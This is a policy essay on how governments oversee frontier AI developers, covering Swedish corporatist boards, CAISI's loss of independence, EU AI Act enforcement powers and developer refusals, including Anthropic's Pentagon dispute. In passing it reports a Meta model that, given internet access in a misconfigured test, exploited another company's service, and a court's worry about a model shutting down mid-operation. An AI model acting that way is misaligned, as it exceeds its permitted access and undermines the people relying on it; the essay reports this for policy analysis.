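Rothstein found a way to test whether holding a seat changes what the holder does. Swedish ministries are small, and about 170 semi-independent agencies carry out policy. Ministers cannot tell an agency how to decide a particular case, so its board has real power. Unions and employers had held seats on such boards since early in the twentieth century.

From the mid-1970s the Employers' Confederation campaigned for lower public spending while its representatives sat on the boards of agencies that spent heavily. Each agency had to send the government a budget request every year, and by law its board decided what to ask for. Rothstein compared the confederation's public statements with what its representatives did in these decisions, using the records of five welfare agencies from 1974 to 1983, which covered about 50 decisions. The agencies handled jobs, workplace safety,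 schools, universities and social insurance, and accounted for 43% of the national budget at the start of the period.

The employers' members never called for a vote, or recorded a formal objection, in favour of a smaller budget than the year before. They also never asked an agency to cut back its existing work. They objected five times to a new task, and so to the size of an increase, always at the agency for jobs. Over the ten years the five agencies' staff grew from 8,970 to 14,385, and their budgets rose 46% after inflation. Rothstein also compared the agencies' requests with what the government then proposed to parliament in two years, one under the Social Democrats and one under their opponents. Both governments offered the agencies less than the employers' members had agreed to request.

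Later accounts oversimplify the result. For example, Richard Hoefer (1996), in *Swedish Corporatism in Social Welfare Policy, 1986-1994*, writes that the employers never voted against raising an agency's budget, which leaves out the five objections.

One reading of these records is that the agencies captured the employers' representatives. Some had sat on the same board for more than 15 years, and one, Lars-Gunnar Albåge, had been on the social insurance board since 1963. Albåge told Rothstein that he saw himself as an ordinary board member with special competence, although the employers' confederation had officially described its role on that board as the companies' spokesman. Stellan Artin, who sat on the board for jobs, said that members came to understand better why the agency acted as it did, and that colleagues sometimes asked them afterwards why on earth they had agreed to something.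 In 1985 the confederation complained of "double loyalties and ambiguous mandates".

In the other explanation, the employers knew what they gained from a seat. The agencies had wide discretion over individual companies, especially on jobs and workplace safety, and a seat gave the confederation some say in how officials used it. The confederation could also offer that protection to firms as a reason to join. Opposing the budget every year might have damaged relations with the staff who made these decisions. Albåge said he weighed the policies he disliked against decisions that had turned out less badly than he might have expected.

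Rothstein leans towards the first explanation. He thinks the labour movement, which had largely designed the boards, used them to win its main opponent's cooperation while giving up little. His evidence for the employers' silence is stronger than his evidence for the reason behind it. The minutes recorded decisions and formal objections but hardly any of the discussion, so the employers may have persuaded a board to reduce a request before it reached a vote. He did not measure what the employers' member companies got from the agencies, which would distinguish capture from a bargain, or compare these agencies with ones where employers had no seat. The confederation was also absent from the schools board for part of the period, because a non-socialist government removed it in 1981.

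Developers would probably be less docile than the employers' members, who were approving the use of taxpayers' money, because a company on the EU taskforce is discussing rules that it must pay to follow. The pull that Artin described could still affect the company's staff. A compliance team that has spent a year working with the AI Office on how to interpret the Code will not want to hear its chief executive call the Code unworkable, and may advise against leaving.

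Albåge also said that the confederation would not leave while the unions kept their seats. Rothstein predicted that it would stay for the foreseeable future, but it withdrew in 1991. Officials may keep consulting groups that leave a board. Hoefer surveyed Swedish groups active in welfare policy and found that the share the government regularly consulted was 90% in 1986 and 95% in 1994. His survey covers many kinds of organisation, so it is only weak evidence about employers in particular. Still, it suggests that a developer could give up a formal seat and keep much of its access.

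### When a body loses its independence

So far the developer's reasons for staying or leaving have been self-interested. A company might also argue that it ought to leave because the body no longer deserves the credibility that the company's participation gives it. Events at CAISI, the American testing centre, have made that argument easier to make.

In April 2026 the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the president's executive order. The next director resigned after a few months, and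 the head of NIST has been filling in since. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million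 a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The case for leaving is partly that a developer that stays may help to mislead the public. People outside government find CAISSI's tests reassuring because they assume that its scientists report what they find. If political appointees can suppress or change the findings, the developer knows that this reassurance is worthless. It might also fear what officials will do with its information. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission sits on the Super Intelligence Force while his agency investigates several of the companies that the Force deals with. And since CAISSI no longer publishes its assessments, the public learns little from the developer's help.

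The centre is still testing models, however, and nobody else in the civilian government does this work. Officials who see unpublished results can still warn a power company or delay a purchase. A company that leaves would presumably turn to private evaluators, whose access it can limit and whose contracts it can end, or to the standards body that the largest developers are setting up, which Austin notes has no regulator above it. Either way, the company would be choosing its own overseer. The president who wants closer control of the centre was elected, unlike the company's executives. His officials may still be dishonest about test results, but his election weakens a company's claim to be the better judge of who should see them.

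The complaint is also odd coming from a developer. If the critics are right that officials may soften findings to please the industry, developers benefit and the public has the grievance. OpenAI has avoided this difficulty by continuing to work with the centre, urging officials to preserve the centre's power, and asking policymakers to increase its funding.

The argument about false reassurance is a good reason for a company to withdraw its name, by resigning from a council, staying away from a signing ceremony or saying publicly that the results are no longer independent. None of these steps deprives officials of evidence. The argument is a much weaker reason to withdraw a model. A developer that does so should at least give the same access to another evaluator that it cannot dismiss, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and let that evaluator publish. If it gives the model to nobody,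 it avoids being tested, and outsiders would be right to suspect that this was its aim.

Campaign groups face a purer version of the choice, since endorsement is most of what they contribute. One group's representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that by staying in the drafting of the EU Code they let officials "rubber stamp it", but that the minimum standards might fall further if they left. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the drafting, which removed one voice for stricter rules, whereas a developer that left a testing scheme would remove the systems to be tested.

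### What US law says about balance

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that advise the president or a federal agency and include people from outside the government. It requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and calls for safeguards against undue influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. Committees must normally announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their papers available.

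Much of AI oversight falls outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act. CAISSI is not an advisory committee, so the act does not govern its independence. The act exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, and the Super Intelligence Force appears to be one. The secretary of homeland security may also exempt that department's committees. The act does apply to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump has asked for a report on AI risks.

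Where the act applies, it binds the officials who choose the members but obliges nobody to serve. It also protects a balance of viewpoints rather than particular companies. If OpenAI resigned from a committee, officials could replace it with a rival or a former industry engineer and argue that the committee was still balanced. That would be harder to argue if developers resigned en masse.

Courts disagree about whether anyone can enforce the act's balance rule. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected a claim from a health group that wanted its viewpoint represented on trade committees, ruling that the act gave judges no usable standard for balance. But in 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that a commission on policing, whose members all came from law enforcement, had broken the act, and ordered it to stop work until it complied. The plaintiff in that case was a civil rights organisation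 that officials had left out, so a developer that had resigned its own seat would struggle to make the same complaint.

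## What a government can do when developers refuse

A developer that withholds a model or gives up a seat on an oversight body has to guess how officials will respond. The mildest responses take a government almost no effort, while the harshest take years or hurt the public along with the company. Officials can skip the milder responses or use several at once.

| Response | Legal basis | Time needed | Main limit |
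|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on without the developer | None needed | None | Officials lose its unreleased models and records |
| Replace it with a rival or another source | Ordinary power to appoint and hire | Days to months | Works better for seats than for models |
| Publish its absence | None needed, though confidentiality terms may forbid it | Days | Customers, investors or voters have to care |
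| Demand information by law | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92; US Federal Trade Commission Act; congressional subpoenas; state laws | Weeks to months | Officials must know what to ask for |
| Withhold contracts | Control over government purchasing | Weeks to months | Agencies may need the product |
| Restrict its products | EU AI Act, Article 93; US export controls | Days or weeks in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Users lose the product too |
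| Pass a new law | The legislature | Usually a year or more | Votes, and in the US the president's veto |

### Carrying on, replacing and naming

Officials can sometimes carry on without a developer that refuses. Suppose six developers send their models to a testing institute and one stops. If that developer's models are usually the third best, the institute still knows roughly what the best models can do. But if they are several months ahead of everyone else's, the institute no longer knows what attackers will soon be able to do, and its advice to hospitals and power companies will be out of date.

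A government can readily replace a developer who refuses a council seat, since an official can appoint a rival's chief executive or a retired engineer within days. A rival's model is a weaker substitute for the developer's own, because it may behave differently even if it is equally capable.

A government can also easily publicize a developer's absence, but there is little evidence that this works. Britain's AI Security Institute published a letter about Mythos 5.1, and by the following month it was testing the latest models. But the White House had reportedly asked only for a delay, so the institute might have gained access without the letter.

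Secrecy prevents the government from naming companies under the American review framework, and the European Commission has also chosen not to name companies. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reported that spokesman Thomas Regnier would not identify the companies that received the Commission's first legal demands. He said these were simple requests for information and that dialogue with all the companies continued.

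### The first legal demands from Brussels

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand information (Article 91), then access to the model (Article 92), then changes to the model or its removal from the market (Article 93). In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes its informal meetings with developers as a "first tool of choice" and keeps these powers for cases where talking is not enough.

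The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives this date. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, gives 29 August, but that cannot be right because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 August.

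One set of requests, about safety, went to developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protect models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they follow their advice, and how they monitor models after release (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). It also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

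The other set concerned copyright. According to Mondaq, it went to companies that had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires and had also stayed out of the informal talks. Mondaq and Nemko Digital say this set alone went to more than 30 companies, but the Commission's figures suggest that 30 was roughly the total for both sets. Regnier gave "more than 30" for safety and copyright together, and Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported.

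Staying out of voluntary talks therefore led to a legal demand for these companies within a month of the Commission gaining the power to send one. But contact with the Commission did not guarantee exemption. According to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission, but OpenAI and Anthropic received one although they had also been in contact with it. Several Chinese companies also received requests.

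### Whether a company must reply

The law requires a reply to these requests. Their title, "Simple request for information", causes confusion because in EU competition law a company may decline a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a false answer. Mondaq describes the same rule for certain AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) that the AI Office supervises under Article 75.

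The August requests went to providers of the underlying models, and a different article governs those requests. In the European Commission's published text, *Article 91* requires that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Under *Article 101*, a provider risks a fine if it gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or if it intentionally or negligently fails to comply with the request. Because Article 101 expressly covers silence, a company would have a weak defence if it pointed out that Article 91 requires the letter to warn only about bad answers.

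Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a developer that ignores a request for information faces the same maximum fine as for the other offences listed there, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets no lower limit for those offences. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent Alphabet. Fines must be proportionate, so the fine for ignoring a single letter would probably be far lower.

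The companies that were asked about safety did answer. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A fine can only make a company hand over records it has kept.

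### Access to the model, and removal from the market

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can demand the model itself. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's version, also allows this when the office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. In July the Commission adopted detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, on how far the access can go:

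- It can include the source code, the computers that host the model and the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.
- It can extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach.
- The developer must not impose technical limits that would materially impede the test, which would probably rule out leaving the safeguards on.
- The Commission can make the developer turn off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the testers do.

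British and American testers have no legal right to any of this. But the Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, so a developer that keeps its newest model for its own staff, or sells it only in America, could argue that the Commission has no right to test it. Providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials might at least learn that the model exists.

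*Article 93, EU AI Act* allows the European Commission to order a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. If the provider offers commitments during talks instead, the Commission can make them binding. A provider that starts by refusing access may therefore end up promising changes it would not have volunteered.

The July rules add a faster route by letting the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on its face shows a breach. Ignoring a letter would not by itself meet that test. The Commission adopted the rules under provisions that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, so a company might argue in court that the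 rules cannot create a power to halt sales.

A fine takes much longer. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, and each formal step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, or longer if a court case suspends it. The process may take about as long as it has under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, where the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. A developer can release several generations of models in two years, so the fine might concern a model that is no longer in use.

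The AI Office unit that oversees the most advanced models is also small, according to Christoph, who cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU employ at least 160 people on this work by 2030. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). It is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, so this alternative still relies partly on the companies.

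Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials search a model developer's offices or question its staff. The AI Office can do both when it investigates AI systems that a developer has built on its own model. A company might still obstruct a search. In December 2025 the Commission inspected the Irish premises of Temu, a shopping site, under a separate law on foreign subsidies. It later accused Temu of failing to comply with several requests for documents (Sorainen, 2026).

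Removing a model would also hurt its European users. Virkkunen wants Europe to develop its own models faster so that it does not depend on American and Chinese ones. Until it does, banning a leading model would deprive European companies of a tool that their foreign competitors could still use. Developers know this, so they have reason to doubt that the Commission would ban a model over a refusal to share information. In November three campaign groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

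### American powers

In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supplies, to order developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, leaving officials with older, more general laws.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, has broad powers to demand information. Its 2026 demands to AI companies fall under a law that long predates AI and bans unfair or deceptive business practices. An FTC investigator can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, for documents, written answers or testimony. The recipient can ask the agency to narrow or cancel it. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance. The company risks contempt of court only if it disobeys that order, so a determined company can delay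 for months.

The FTC can also order companies to file reports for a general study, even if it suspects no one of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Neither power is designed for testing models. An investigator can ask whether a company lied about its safety tests, but would struggle to justify demanding an unreleased model to run new tests on it.

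The FTC's authority over deception gives companies a reason not to make promises. The White House accord of September is not enforceable, but a company that advertises its commitment to outside audits and then skips them may be deceiving its customers. Because a company that never signed has made no such commitment, a cautious company's lawyers could advise against joining a voluntary scheme even when its managers have no objection to the tests.

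Congress can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. From January their committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony that Republican chairs might not have sought. Enforcing a subpoena is harder, because a criminal case for contempt of Congress needs a prosecutor from the Justice Department, which answers to the president, and a civil suit can last longer than the Congress that brought it.

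State law already makes some disclosure compulsory. California's 2025 act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law requires incident reports within 72 hours. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is little to a company with billions in revenue. California's act also lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, and does not give the state a right to test the models. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but overriding them would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

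Federal agencies can also stop buying from a developer. They could make testing a condition of purchase without a new law. The Pentagon went as far as blacklisting Anthropic in a dispute over military use. The threat is weaker against a developer that earns little from government work or whose product an agency depends on.

The government can also limit who uses a model. In June 2026 it ordered restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Export-control law is the most obvious basis for such an order. The Commerce Department can notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, effective immediately and without public rulemaking. It did this in 2022 for Nvidia's most advanced chips. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export, so a broad order might keep some of a developer's own engineers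 from their work.

An export order punishes a company quickly and painfully, but it gives officials no information about the model and sends foreign customers to rivals, including Chinese ones. It can also shut out testers in friendly countries.

### Why companies volunteer

Companies often volunteer for something mild to avoid something worse. Political scientists call this cooperation "in the shadow of hierarchy", meaning that officials get more from negotiation when they could impose a rule if the talks failed. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built a theory of enforcement on a similar idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at its wide base, warnings and fines above it, and the loss of a company's licence at the top. They argued that a regulator able to use the harshest penalties will mostly need only persuasion, because companies would rather cooperate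 at that stage. Companies can easily ignore a regulator that can only persuade, or one whose single drastic penalty everybody knows it will not use.

The American chemical industry offers some support for this view. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry's trade association required its members to adopt a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. For years the code had no outside checks or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members improved their environmental records more slowly than non-members. Companies with poor records may have joined for the good publicity, so the code did not necessarily slow their improvement.

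The EU's training-data rule is a more recent example. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to publish a summary of their training data, but the Commission could not punish violations until August 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries as of March 2026. It reviews five summaries from other developers and gives four a passing grade, including those from small open-source teams. Compliance was evidently possible, and the largest companies could most easily have afforded it. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027, which excuses some of the missing summaries but not those for newer models.

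A legal threat should work when refusing has a higher expected cost than volunteering. Suppose voluntary testing costs a developer $10 million a year and a compulsory scheme would cost it $100 million. If refusing would raise the chance of the compulsory scheme by 20 percentage points, the expected cost of refusing is $20 million, so the company should volunteer. If it would raise the chance by only 4 points, the expected cost is $4 million, and the company saves money by refusing.

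A company has a reason to volunteer only if refusing would leave it worse off, so a law that will pass whether or not it volunteers gives it no such reason. The EU Code of Practice avoids this problem because its signatories get lighter treatment under a law that binds everyone.

In the United States, President Trump's opposition to robust regulation makes the threat of a federal law weak for now. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). One violation lasting a year could cost a company about $91 million. But Trump can veto any such bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which Democrats could reach only with many Republican votes.

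More American developers agreed to government testing in 2026, and six companies signed the White House accord, although this theory predicts that developers would drift away from voluntary oversight. Some of the pressure presumably came from the European Union and the states, but the president's powers are a more likely explanation. A president who opposes regulation can still cancel contracts, restrict exports and start investigations, so a chief executive invited to the White House has good reason to attend and sign even if Congress never passes a law.

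This kind of pressure is better at getting companies to sign agreements than at getting them to share unflattering evidence. Under a statute, a company knows what it must hand over and what the penalty is for refusing. When the penalty depends on the president's mood, the company may decide it is safest to be friendly in public and reveal as little as possible. It also has to plan for a successor who might want stricter rules after Trump's term ends in January 2029. Companies that refused to cooperate before then would have given supporters of a compulsory scheme their best argument.

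## What happened when one AI developer refused

Four disputes since 2023 show how governments have treated individual developers that refused to cooperate or threatened to. OpenAI talked of leaving the European Union. Meta rejected the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI accepted only one chapter of it. Meta also stayed out of American model testing after its rivals had joined. The companies faced only minor consequences in these three disputes. Anthropic faced severe consequences for turning down the Pentagon, but that dispute did not involve an oversight body.

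### OpenAI talks of leaving the EU

In spring 2023 the European Parliament was settling its position on the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed before ChatGPT existed. The proposal put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Some legislators wanted to treat general-purpose systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, whatever people used them for.

On 24 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, publicly called this blackmail. On 26 May Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

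EU officials had little reason to believe Altman's threat to leave. OpenAI would have given up a market of about 450 million people to its rivals. It had also just changed its product to return to Italy. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. Within a month it had added privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and had restored access. Having made these changes to return to one member state, OpenAI was unlikely to leave all 27.

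OpenAI still got much of what it wanted, though Altman's threat probably had little to do with it. The text that Parliament adopted in June gave models like GPT-4 their own set of duties instead of classing them all as high-risk, and the final law kept that approach. OpenAI had been arguing for this privately since 2022, as Time magazine reported that June. France, Germany and Italy also pushed for lighter rules late in the negotiations, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral.

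### Meta and xAI turn down the EU Code

The Commission published the finished Code in July 2025 and invited every provider of general-purpose models to sign. Meta announced on 18 July that it would not. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed the safety and security chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach.

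Meta's refusal to sign the voluntary code was easy to believe because it had already kept a product off the EU market, which meant giving up much more. Since 2024, the licences for its Llama models that handle both images and text had excluded companies based in the EU.

Neither Meta nor xAI appears to have faced serious consequences for this so far. The Commission does not seem to have fined either company under the AI Act since it gained the power to do so in August 2026. Because it does not name the companies it questions, outsiders cannot tell whether either has had to answer extra requests for information.

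xAI has had other trouble in Brussels. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation after Grok, the company's chatbot, produced sexualised images of real people. It did so under the Digital Services Act, and would presumably have done the same if xAI had signed the whole Code.

Some of the Commission's patience is probably due to a staff shortage. Soares reported in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Fining an American company also carries political risk. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price".

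Meta's refusal could become more of a burden. In October it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. Without the Code, Meta has to find its own way to show that such a model complies. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that publishing the model's weights could reduce Meta's obligations, since the Act exempts free and open models from some of the documentation. Meta had not said whether it would publish them. However, the exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, so if Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, publishing the weights would probably save Meta little work.

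### Meta and the American testing centre

In June 2026, when Meta was the last large American developer without a CAISI agreement, officials were pressing the company by email to submit its most capable models, according to a New York Times report that Stanciuc relays. Meta did not publicly confirm what the emails said. The headline of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, appears to be Meta's reply.

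More than five months later, neither Meta nor the centre appears to have announced an agreement. Meta may still have shown the government something, since the White House invited it to the August briefing on the separate review scheme. The terms of that scheme were still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta submitted Muse Wonder before releasing it.

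The scheme's exemption for open-weight models also helped Meta more than most of its rivals because it covered Meta's Llama, according to the Reuters report *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). That left Meta with only closed models to submit, such as the larger Muse models.

The same report described an incident that might have led officials to press harder. Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for Meta, had misconfigured a test and given a Meta model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Meta disclosed this the same week as the White House briefing, but no public ultimatum followed.

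In September Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, under which Meta committed to much less than it would under a testing agreement. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord does not specify who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*).

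On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed on deadlines, which are listed in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to have an internal monitoring team and an outside auditor by the end of December. By the end of January it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a board committee should have met to review its compliance. Meta's auditor may run many of the tests that CAISI would run, but the results will go to Meta's own directors.

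The government had little reason to worry about Meta's absence in June because Meta's models were behind those of its competitors. When Meta launched its first Muse Spark model in April, it reported that the model ranked fourth on one capability index, scoring 52 against 57 for the leaders. CAISI already had access to better models from other companies. If Muse Wonder has caught up, as Meta says, Meta's absence matters more now than it did when officials sent the emails.

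### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about terms of use, not oversight, but it is evidence of how a government treats a developer that refuses something the government badly wants.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR* covers the collapse of Anthropic's contract. The military had been using Claude since March 2025 under a special usage policy, and by early 2026 Claude was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

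In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in its court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it then dropped every restriction except two. It would not allow the mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

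The dispute came to a head within a few weeks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out most of the dates from the court's opinion:

- In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept.
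- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said that military contractors could no longer do business with the company.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had threatened that if Anthropic did not give in, he would apply the supply chain label to it, which officials normally keep for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply the model without its limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The contradiction also suggests that the Pentagon relied heavily on Claude at the time.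 The military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February, even though the talks had failed.

### The Pentagon's reasons and the rivals' deals

The Pentagon mainly argued that it could not depend on a model whose maker decided what the model would refuse to do. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, put it more bluntly on CNBC in November, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management" and weapons development and asking who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview at length.

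Michael's list is longer than the two limits Anthropic describes, and the appeals court's opinion also mentions only two. If the terms had banned all weapons work, the majority, which sided with the Pentagon, would have had good reason to say so. An official could still fairly worry that a ban on autonomous warfare might also restrict battlefield software, because it is hard to say exactly when a human stops making the decision.

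The Pentagon found substitutes almost at once. xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems earlier that week. OpenAI announced its own deal on the evening of 27 February, hours after Trump's order. It accepted "all lawful purposes", but said that the contract reflected existing law and policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI would keep control of its own safeguards. Critics replied that limits based on existing law would no longer hold if the law were changed to remove them. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

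OpenAI therefore won, at least on paper, something close to one of the limits the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. The Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier having the final say on them. Or officials may have wanted a deal with some company by the end of that week and been prepared to concede more. The public criticism that led to the amendment came partly from people who admired Anthropic's stand, so Anthropic's refusal may have improved OpenAI's contract.

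Replacing Claude took the Pentagon much longer than signing the new deals. It gave itself 180 days and was working towards a final deadline of 30 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. So it needed about seven months to remove a model it used heavily, even though it strongly wanted to do so and rivals were willing to step in.

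### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

The first law, section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation made under this law, and on 27 August she struck it down. She found that it did not meet the law's terms, and that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism. She wrote that officials had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company. Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The National Law Review describes her injunction as permanent.

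The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld this designation by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" must imply bad intent because it comes after words like "sabotage". But Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

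The majority accepted that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude and might add more. Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that Katsas referred to the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail. The majority also held that the department had broken the law's rules on giving a company notice and a chance to respond, but that following them would not have changed the outcome.

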